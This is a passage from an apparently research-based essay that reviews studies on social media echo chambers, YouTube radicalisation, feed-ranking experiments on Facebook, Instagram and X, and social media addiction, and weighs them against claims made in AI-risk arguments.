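One common method is to map whom people follow, or whose posts they share, on a single platform. If left-wing and right-wing users each mostly share posts from their own side, the map splits in two. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) applies this method to the 2020 American election. The media accounts that people retweeted formed a left-wing and a right-wing cluster, and so did the politicians. However, the clusters overlapped unevenly. Right-wing users shared media audiences across the divide at rates of up to 53%, compared with no more than 30% for left-wing users.

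A retweet usually signals approval, so a map of retweets shows what people endorse but not what they saw and didn't share. It also leaves out most users. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that a small number of accounts do the vast majority of the sharing, and that their owners are more partisan than users who don't post about politics.

The other method tries to add up everything a person reads or watches. The two can give opposite answers about the same person. Suppose that Maya, an invented user, follows 50 political accounts on X, 45 of them on the left, and reposts only the left-wing ones. By the first method she lives in an echo chamber, since 90% of the political accounts she follows and all of her reposts are on one side. Her news for a whole week, in minutes, looks like this:

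| Source | Left | Right | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts on X | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Network television news | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A conservative podcast | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All news | 54 | 36 | 210 | 300 |

Left-wing sources take up 54 of Maya's 300 minutes, or 18%. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) counts people as segregated if at least half of their news time goes to partisan sources on one side, or three quarters under a stricter definition. Maya is far below both thresholds. If she swapped network news for a left-leaning cable channel and kept using X as before, her share would rise to 68%, and she would count as segregated under the looser definition but not the stricter one.

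This choice of method explains much of the disagreement in the literature. A systematic review of 129 studies found that those based on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, often support the echo chamber hypothesis. Studies of the full range of media people are exposed to, including surveys, tend to challenge it. The review also attributed the lack of consensus to differences between regions, political systems, cultures and platforms. Much of the research is about the United States, which has two parties and unusually partisan television. There is little research on messaging apps or short videos.

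Counting the studies on each side wouldn't settle the question. Publication bias may well make closed groups look more common than they are, because a sealed-off community makes a more striking paper than people with mixed reading habits. The studies also don't all test the same thing. Diaz Ruiz (2026), in *Echo chamber dynamics on social media*, thinks the results are mixed partly because nobody can reduce the hypothesis to a single testable claim. Some researchers still write as though the dispute were over. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field, calls algorithmic amplification "a core mechanism in the formation and persistence of echo chambers".

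### How many people are enclosed?

Studies that measure people's news use across many outlets find few people in echo chambers. *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers* uses surveys from seven countries and estimates that about 5% of internet news users are in one. In each country, more people read no online news than are in an echo chamber. The American figure is closer to 10%, according to RDI, a pro-democracy group that summarised the research.

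Muise and colleagues analysed billions of browsing and viewing events from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that about 4% of Americans were segregated through online news and 17% through television. Under the strictest definitions of a partisan source and a one-sided news diet, the online figure fell to about 1%.

Most people in online echo chambers also left them within a month. Of the people who had a left-wing online news diet in one month, 20.6% still had it the next month and 1.9% had it after six months. For right-wing diets, the figures were 29.1% and 6.3%. Television viewers were several times more likely to keep a partisan news diet.

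These figures have a large gap because the team recorded browsing only on desktop computers. The University of Pennsylvania's *On partisan "Echo Chambers"* notes that people may see much more partisan material, or even less, on their phones. The television and browsing records also came from separate groups of people, so the researchers never saw any one person's whole news diet, like the one the table shows for Maya. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) calls this an open problem, because isolation depends on everything a person uses and researchers find it hard to link one person's accounts across platforms.

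The figures may also be too low because much news isn't political. A socialist and a conservative can read the same weather forecast, which makes their political reading look more alike than it is. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (Mangold, Schoch and Stier, 2024) therefore separated political articles from other news in the browsing histories of more than 7,000 people in six countries. Liberals and conservatives overlapped less in their political reading than in their other news reading, most of all in the United States. Conservatives there came closest to living in an echo chamber. Many read Fox News or sites further to the right and had little contact with the political centre.

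But most people in the study read very little political news of any kind. News sites' share of website visits ranged from 0.8% in the United States to 2.7% in Spain. In each country, at least half of the participants never spent more than two minutes on a political article in three months. For them, knowing too little about politics is a bigger worry than reading only one side.

### Outlets or stories?

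Researchers usually score a whole outlet by who shares it, but two groups can share the same newspaper and have few articles in common. On Green and colleagues' scale, an outlet that only Democrats share gets −1, and one that only Republicans share gets +1. The *Wall Street Journal* scored −0.34 on Twitter, close to the platform's average of −0.39. But Republicans shared its opinion pieces attacking the investigation of Donald Trump, while Democrats shared its reporting on Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen.

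Green and colleagues scored individual stories in two large datasets, one from Twitter and one from Facebook. On Facebook, 91% of the *Journal*'s stories had an audience clearly different from the newspaper's average audience, as did 21% of stories in the *New York Times*. The average was most misleading for the outlets that looked most moderate. They call the result a "curation bubble", in which people with the same politics share congenial stories from many sources with each other.

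This changed Munger's mind. He had argued several times that fears of echo chambers were exaggerated, and the evidence for that view came mostly from scores for whole outlets. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) also persuaded him with *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, which used data on 208 million American users. They found high segregation and a substantial part of the news that only conservatives visited. Munger points out that when they analyzed stories instead of outlets, the conservative part grew and a sizeable liberal one appeared.

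The story-level studies are good reason to doubt low estimates based on outlets, but they don't show that the true number is high. If all of Maya's *Journal* articles were ones that circulate only among Democrats, left-leaning material would rise from 18% to 38% of her week, which is still under half. A story that only one side shares may also be accurate. Its readers then have a lopsided picture of the world because of what they don't see, which is a milder problem than believing false things. Munger thinks the biggest weakness is the age of the data, which end in December 2018 for Twitter and early 2021 for Facebook, because feeds have become much more algorithmic since then.

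### Is the algorithm responsible?

A one-sided feed is a filter bubble only if the algorithm narrowed it. Facebook (2015) published figures on this for users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Stories that cut across ideological lines made up 29.5% of the hard news their friends shared, 28.9% of the hard news in their feeds, and 24.9% of the hard news they clicked on. Ranking lowered the share by 0.6 percentage points, and the users' own clicks lowered it by another 4.

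Facebook had an obvious interest in that result, and the people in the sample were a small and probably unusual minority. The larger study by González-Bailón and colleagues reported that what the algorithm showed users was more segregated than what they could have seen. Solomon Messing, who worked on the 2015 research at Facebook, disputed this in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he pointed out that the increase appears when the data are grouped by outlet but not when they are grouped by story. At the story level, ranking slightly increased segregation for links from friends and Pages but reduced it for links from Facebook groups, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

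Messing's argument is stronger, because grouping by outlet treats everything on YouTube as equally moderate, and González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned against grouping this way. But as Messing also says, neither study covers the algorithms that suggest friends, Pages and groups. If those suggestions filled a person's network with like-minded people, the feed would be one-sided before any ranking. Experiments that change a feed's ranking address part of this question, but they too start from the network a person already has.

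### What happened when Facebook showed people less from their own side

The evidence so far is about what people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of whether that changes what they think. Researchers from universities and from Meta, Facebook's owner, ran the experiment together during the 2020 presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no money from Meta, which could not block publication.

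The researchers first measured what all active adult American users saw on Facebook. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers counted a friend, Page or group as like-minded if it leaned clearly the same way as the user. For the median user, 50.4% of the feed came from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. For 20.6% of users, more than three quarters of the feed came from like-minded sources. These figures cover everything a source posts, so a conservative's baby photos count as like-minded content for a conservative friend. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

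The team randomly assigned the experiment's 23,377 participants to two groups. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in one group's feeds and left the other group's feeds unchanged. Like-minded content made up an average of 53.7% of the unchanged feeds and 36.2% of the altered ones, or 143 and 92 posts on a typical day.

Content from opposing sources filled some of the space, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%, but content from sources in neither camp rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. People also saw slightly less uncivil language and fewer posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. They partly offset the change themselves, because they were more likely than people in the other group to react to a like-minded post when they saw one.

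Participants' opinions did not measurably change. The team had named eight main outcomes in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on voting and views of the candidates, was 0.056, towards slightly more partisan consistency. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every outcome. None of their 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with especially one-sided feeds or extreme views, was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

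The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is strong evidence that Facebook could not have calmed American politics in 2020 by showing people less from their own side. It is weaker evidence about whether echo chambers polarise people, because views that hardened over ten years may not soften in three months, least of all during a bitter election. The researchers reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have done harm, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect. Even the altered feeds held more from the user's own side than from the other.

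The rest of people's lives also stayed the same. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) cites an estimate that news of all kinds makes up 14% of the average American's media diet, and that most of this news comes from television. Changing one feed may alter too little of what people hear to have an effect. If so, we can learn little from the null result about someone who gets nearly all their politics from one closed source, but we can learn something about the typical user, who is the subject of most warnings about social media.

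### The case for worrying about small groups

Even a few thousand committed people can affect politics by filling a town hall, harassing an official or dominating a primary election that most voters ignore. If the people in closed groups are unusually active, finding that they are a small share of users is not very reassuring. A small share can also be a large number of people. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, so the roughly one-fifth with the most one-sided feeds comes to about 48 million people.

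There is good evidence, reviewed by Green and colleagues, that the people who do most of the political sharing on social media are also more active in politics offline than other users. They choose which stories reach everyone else, so a person who sees varied news may still get much of it from people who don't.

Some places online are also far more closed than Facebook. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) compares mainstream platforms with "alt-tech" ones, smaller alternatives that often attract people who have left the big sites or been banned from them. Users of the alt-tech platforms shared content that almost exclusively matched the platform's dominant view. Telegram channels are even more closed, and *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) presents them as a limiting case. Subscribers pick a political channel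 that broadcasts to them, and nothing in the design brings in an opposing view, so this isolation doesn't require a recommendation algorithm.

Such groups may be hard to open from outside. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment that tried to bring new connections into the networks of people who followed misinformation accounts, but did not change whom they followed.

This argument is weakest on cause and effect. People who join an alt-tech platform or a partisan channel have often made up their minds already, and they might have been just as active without it. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* says that these platforms aid radicalisation and lead from talk online to action offline, but it measures only how uniform they are. To show that a closed group caused the harm, a study would have to follow people from before they joined and compare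 them with similar people who didn't. Even that would not show that members live in an echo chamber, since a Telegram subscriber may also get news from other sources, such as television.

Muise and colleagues calculate that Americans with segregated television diets cast around 16% of the votes in the 2020 presidential election, more than 24 states and the District of Columbia combined. A minority of that size can matter, but these people were watching cable news. The minority with segregated diets online was about a quarter as large.

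### Which versions of the claim hold up

Good evidence shows that people on social media mostly connect with people and share content from their own political side, and that American Facebook users see much more from that side than from the other. It also shows that a minority get very one-sided news, and that some small platforms are close to politically uniform. A writer on AI risk can say any of this without overstating the evidence.

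The evidence that most people are sealed off from opposing views is weak, though it is stronger for political stories in the United States than older studies of outlets suggested. The evidence for filter bubbles in Pariser's sense is weaker still, because feed ranking seems to add little to the filtering that already results from people's friends and clicks. Hinton's sentence is true only if an algorithm created the echo chambers and the echo chambers divided people. The best evidence on Facebook supports neither claim, at least for ranking in 2020 and over a few months.

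Nobody has properly tested whether years in a one-sided feed change a person, or what happens to people who grow up with one. Researchers also know little about echo chambers in private messaging, on short-video apps or in countries with many political parties. They can't yet say whether closed groups make their members more extreme or just attract people who already are. Chatbots that agree with their users are a different case, and studies of whose posts people see can't show how those chatbots affect people.

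## Do recommendation algorithms radicalise or polarise people?

In 2018, Tufekci argued that YouTube led people from each video to a more extreme one, whatever the subject. Researchers call this a rabbit hole. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from a filter bubble, in which recommendations match the user's views but don't grow more extreme. No single study follows people from a recommendation to a change in their views, so the evidence has to come from several studies, each with gaps.

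### Who moved towards the far right?

The best-known evidence that people move towards more extreme videos comes from YouTube comments. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into four groups. Alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas. "Alt-lite" channels denied being white supremacist but often flirted with the same ideas. "Intellectual Dark Web" channels featured academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects. Large media channels, such as Vox, were the comparison group.

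The researchers then checked whether people who had commented only on the alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web channels later commented on alt-right ones. Of the people who fitted that description in 2017 and whom the team could still trace in 2018, about 12% had since commented on an alt-right video. That was more than 60,000 people, though most commented on only one or two such videos. Among people who had commented only on the media channels, the figure was under 5%.

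Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had in some earlier year commented only on the two milder groups of channels. Yet nearly nine in ten of the milder channels' commenters did not comment on alt-right videos. Both figures can be true because the milder channels had a far larger audience, so a small share of their commenters could make up much of the alt-right's following.

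Comments are an imperfect sign of radicalisation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define radicalisation as a growing readiness for conflict between groups, including beliefs that justify violence, and they use consumption of alt-right videos as a proxy. They assume that people who comment on a video generally support it. They also label whole channels, although some channels changed over time. The Golden One, one of the most-viewed alt-right channels, began with videos about working out and video games, so a comment on an old workout video could count as exposure to the alt-right. Alt-right channels also published most of their videos from 2016 onwards, so some people may have moved towards them simply because there was much more to watch.

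To see whether YouTube was steering people, the team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who followed them at random. When the simulated user started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations in a row, it came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, the rate was about once in 2,000, even though the simulation ignored the large majority of them, which led to channels outside the study. The recommendations were not personalised, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is hard to draw significant conclusions from them about the algorithm's role in the migration they found.

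### Did recommendations take them there?

In a systematic review of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, six of the seven studies of extremist material implicated the recommendation system in creating pathways to it. One found that a user could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. But a pathway can exist without many people taking it, and those who take it might have found the same videos anyway.

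Recommendations also seem to escalate less than Tufekci feared. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, scored videos from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. As very right-wing automated accounts followed successive recommendations, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79. For very left-wing accounts, it went from −0.75 to −0.79. The accounts started among strongly partisan videos and stayed there, which looks more like a filter bubble than a path to more extreme content.

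*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension log the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. Only 6.1% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Nearly 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Almost half of the visits to these videos came from outside YouTube, such as from links on other social media sites.

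The viewers also differed from other people before the study began. Many participants had answered questions in 2018 that measured hostile sexism, meaning resentment of women. Chen and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a person with the lowest score would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, and a person with the highest score about 51 minutes. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 7 minutes to almost six hours, but the difference suggests that extremist channels mostly serve people who already hold similar views.

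Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time. They included "alternative" channels, a milder category that roughly matches what other researchers call anti-woke.

| The participant… | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| and the video was from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
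| and the participant didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| and the participant didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Under Chen and colleagues' strict conditions, 1.0% of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel. YouTube has about 250 million users in the United States, so the same rate among all of them would mean 2.5 million people in five months. A single visit was enough to count, however, and many of those people may have closed the video in disgust. The conditions could also miss people who had subscribed because of an earlier recommendation, and Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum.

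Records of what people watched and what YouTube offered them don't show what the same people would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimated this using the viewing histories of 125 real users, 93 of whom watched far-right videos and 32 of whom watched mostly centrist ones. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the user had watched. The other three took their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

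On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had chosen. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content and close to zero for centrists. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

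This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not leading committed viewers to more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about how those viewers became committed. The real users had already been seeing YouTube's recommendations, possibly for years. If these had given someone a taste for far-right videos, that taste would be counted as the user's own preference.

### What later studies can't settle

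YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it calls borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. According to Chen and colleagues, the company said that recommendations then produced 50% less viewing of such content and harmful misinformation, but nobody independent had checked this against data on what people watched. Tufekci was writing about the system before this change, and Chen and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied it afterwards, so their findings can't show that she was wrong at the time.

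The people most at risk may also have been radicalised before researchers began recording what people watched. Suppose that in 2017 YouTube recommended an extremist channel to a man who had never heard of it, and he subscribed. Three years later, Chen and colleagues' extension would have recorded him as an existing subscriber who went looking for the channel. To test the old algorithm properly, researchers would have to rebuild YouTube as it was before the change, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues think is impossible.

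Hosseinmardi's team had previously studied browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and found a small, concentrated far-right audience much like the one in 2020. On average, people did not watch more radical content over time or as a session got longer. The records don't show what YouTube was recommending, but if its algorithm had been turning ordinary viewers into extremists on a large scale, viewing of radical content ought to have risen. The earlier data are therefore evidence against mass radicalisation, but they don't show how much the old system did to introduce a smaller number of people to extremist channels.

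### Do slanted or hostile feeds change minds?

Liu and colleagues' experiments partly avoid the problem of the old algorithm, because they made recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. Opinions still hardly moved in the first three experiments, which tested the filter bubble. The fourth tested the rabbit hole by showing 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. Some series stayed equally extreme, while others became more extreme with each video. The researchers detected no difference between the two kinds in their effect on opinions. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people.

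Liu and colleagues defend their average viewing time of 23 minutes as long by the standards of the field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many such studies find effects. A bigger limitation is that, for ethical reasons, they avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, the topics that worry critics most. People may have firmer opinions about gun control than about a conspiracy theory they have never come across.

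Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarise people. That is fair for the claim that slanted recommendations quickly change many people's opinions on familiar issues, but it would be too strong for claims about obscure subjects or effects over several years.

Feelings towards political opponents seem easier to change than opinions on policy, at least when researchers target them directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a reranking experiment on X with 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and distrust of other people. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth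 of what participants saw. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next seven, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, and left the feeds of two comparison groups alone.

Participants rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two halves of the experiment support the same conclusion, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

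Piccardi and colleagues say that a shift of this size equals about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison makes a small effect easier to grasp, but the effect may have faded within days, while the long-term rise has built up over decades. Anger and sadness rose or fell by about four or five points on a 100-point scale while participants were scrolling, but showed no significant difference in the final survey, which participants answered the day after the experiment ended.

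The experiment shows that the hostile posts in X's feed make people like their opponents less. It doesn't show that the algorithm is responsible for those posts, since people who follow angry accounts would also see many of them in a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* partly compares the two feeds, by asking Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm left users with a worse view of the other side than tweets from their chronological feed did. However, the study measured immediate reactions to single tweets, and its authors say it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

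### Switching the algorithm off, and on

In a large experiment during the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists reduced polarisation over issues as one of their hypotheses. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. But the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

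A feed algorithm can affect people's politics even if switching it off has no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found this in an experiment on X, where switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 41% of those who switched the algorithm on had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who didn't.

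The null result came from the larger group of participants, so a small sample can't explain it. Of the 4,965 participants, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues think that part of the explanation is whom people follow. Using a browser extension, they compared what participants would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. It also showed more conservative posts. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off would therefore not have restored their original feed, because a chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows. By the end of the experiment, conservative accounts would have supplied about 24% of the posts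 in the chronological feeds of people who had switched, compared with about 15% for people who had not.

Most people on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 were in a similar position, because the ranked feed was the default and many had used it for years. If it had influenced whom they followed and what they believed, much of that influence would have survived three months of chronological posts. The results from Meta's platforms and from X are therefore compatible, and they agree on the change both experiments tested, which was moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one. The explanation also fits a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised. Leaving removes the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm.

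But the evidence for persistent follows is incomplete. Only 556 people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Of these, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not, a difference with a wide margin of error. The follows can't fully explain why opinions changed, since the algorithm was also showing these people conservative posts throughout the seven weeks. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, and have some of them unfollow their new accounts. Without such a test, a difference in personality remains a possible explanation. People who choose a chronological feed on X tend to be older and better educated than those who don't. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but these users may also care more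 about control, or differ in some other way that the survey missed.

The experiments differ in other respects too:

| Experiment | What changed | For how long | Political opinions | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | More slanted or more extreme videos | One session | Little or no change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved up or down | 7 days | Not a main outcome | About 2 points in each direction |
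| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No detectable change |

The kind of change researchers made to a feed seems to matter more than how long it lasted. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas switching between feeds changes hundreds of things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed had less uncivil content but more untrustworthy news.

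The choice of outcome also matters. Most adults' party loyalty and dislike of the other side are long settled, whereas many people had only just formed an opinion about the Trump investigations in 2023. A shift to the right also doesn't necessarily increase polarisation, because the distance between the parties stays the same if everyone moves equally far. On X, Republicans and independents seem to have shifted while Democrats barely moved, which would have widened the gap on those issues somewhat, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

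The result on X depends on what X's algorithm was promoting in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an algorithm that boosted both sides might have a different effect, and that much depends on the preferences of a platform's owner. Other platforms can have a slant too. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to automated accounts leaned Republican, though the study measured only what the accounts saw. The experiment on X is better evidence that AI systems can influence politics without anyone noticing than the stories about rabbit holes are. The effect it found is small, but a platform's ranking reaches millions of people at once.

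### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The Facebook and Instagram experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, according to Courthouse News. Around the start of November, Meta began making 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit the spread of untrustworthy election news. According to a press release from University College Dublin, where one of the experiment's critics works, these measures cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, and in March 2021 Facebook's algorithm went back to how it had worked before.

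Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not account for changes that made Facebook's ranked feed unusually cautious for more than half of the experiment. The comparison group used this feed, so readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

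This is a serious problem for the finding about untrustworthy content. With the normal algorithm, the difference between the two feeds would probably have been smaller, and might have gone the other way. The objection is less serious for the null result on polarisation. The normal algorithm might have made the comparison group more hostile, in which case switching it off would have made a visible difference. But Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching off an algorithm on another platform, in a year without a presidential election and without the company's help. The experiment that reduced like-minded content on Facebook ran on the same dates, so its results also describe the platform during an emergency.

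The episode started an argument about whether academics should work with platforms at all. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the critique's senior author, and his colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its algorithm to improve its image. Meta had a more obvious motive for changing its algorithm in November 2020, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading, and the critics applauded the changes. But they argue that outsiders could not have ruled out an attempt to improve Meta's image, because platforms don't have to announce such changes.

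Independent research has weaknesses too. Gauthier and colleagues relied mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and their sample was too small to compare many kinds of user. They concede that X could have changed its algorithm during their experiment without their knowing, the same weakness Bagchi and colleagues found in the partnership with Meta. Technology companies also fund some research done without a company's cooperation. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an early version of the YouTube study, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) disclose an unrestricted grant from Meta. YouTube belongs to one of Meta's competitors, so the grant is a weak reason to doubt their results. A dated public record of changes to ranking would improve both kinds of research more than a rule against working with companies.

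The null result would need careful interpretation even without the dispute. Stroud and Tucker, who led the research on the 2020 election, said in NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, but that they didn't know why. The period may have been too short, the platforms may have been around for too long, or people may get their information from many other places.

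### From opinions to violence

Changing someone's opinion is different from radicalising them. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable, but about a fifth of those who stayed on the chronological feed also thought so. Someone can move from the political centre to an ordinary conservative position without coming closer to extremism. The experiments by Liu, Piccardi, Gauthier and their colleagues measured opinions and feelings, not whether people became more willing to support or commit violence.

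Some of the confusion comes from the word "radicalisation". Liu and colleagues use it for any movement towards the extremes of opinion on an issue, so someone who came to want a much higher minimum wage would count. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' definition includes justifying violence, but they counted comments. An AI risk argument that cites both studies for the claim that algorithms radicalise people combines two different claims, and neither study established that an algorithm was the cause.

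The evidence linking recommendations to violence is much thinner than the evidence about what people watch, and some of it consists of individual cases. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention Caleb Cain, who has said that YouTube drew him into the far right, and note that the perpetrators of some terrorist attacks, including the Christchurch mosque shootings, used alt-right rhetoric. Cain's account is good evidence that recommendations can matter in one person's life, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and Cain did not become violent. An attacker's rhetoric shows which ideas he had absorbed but not where he found them.

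Some research does link social media to violent crime. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), which Liu and colleagues cite, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where more people used social media, and this pattern disappeared during internet and Facebook outages. This is better evidence of cause than correlation alone, because an outage is unrelated to how a town feels about refugees. But an outage cuts people off from their friends, groups and messages as well as from the ranked feed, so the study can't show how much the algorithm contributed.

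An experiment like the one on X could not settle this question, since almost none of its participants would ever attack anyone. Researchers would have to start with people who committed violence, obtain their viewing histories and recommendations from the platforms, and compare these with the records of similar people who were not violent. Closing a platform would not make this research unnecessary. According to research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite, users of the right-wing site Parler found conspiracy content elsewhere after it shut down and consumed about as much as before.

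## Is social media addictive, and does it damage mental health?

Vendrov and Nixon called recommender systems "extremely addictive", and Altman wrote that feeds keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. In public debate, such claims usually accompany the claim that social media makes teenagers depressed and anxious. Either could be true without the other. A man may find it hard to stop watching videos at night but suffer no harm beyond some lost time. A girl who spends twenty minutes a day on Instagram and is bullied there may become depressed without ever losing control of her use.

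The main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, both include gambling disorder. The ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which the DSM-5-TR lists only as a condition for further study. Neither lists social media addiction as a disorder in its own right, as *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* points out. Both manuals include depression and anxiety disorders, which doctors diagnose mainly from symptoms and how long they last. Diagnosing depression in a teenager who is always on TikTok therefore doesn't show that TikTok caused it.

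A condition can exist before diagnostic manuals include it, as gaming disorder presumably did. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University in Madrid, says that clinicians see very serious cases, including children who fail at school. She adds that patients rarely seek help for an Instagram addiction. They usually come in with another problem, such as anxiety or drug addiction, and the heavy use emerges during treatment. That makes it hard to tell which problem came first.

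### How many users are addicted?

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, and 5% agreed more firmly, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That 2% is about eight people, so the true figure could plausibly be between 1% and 4%.

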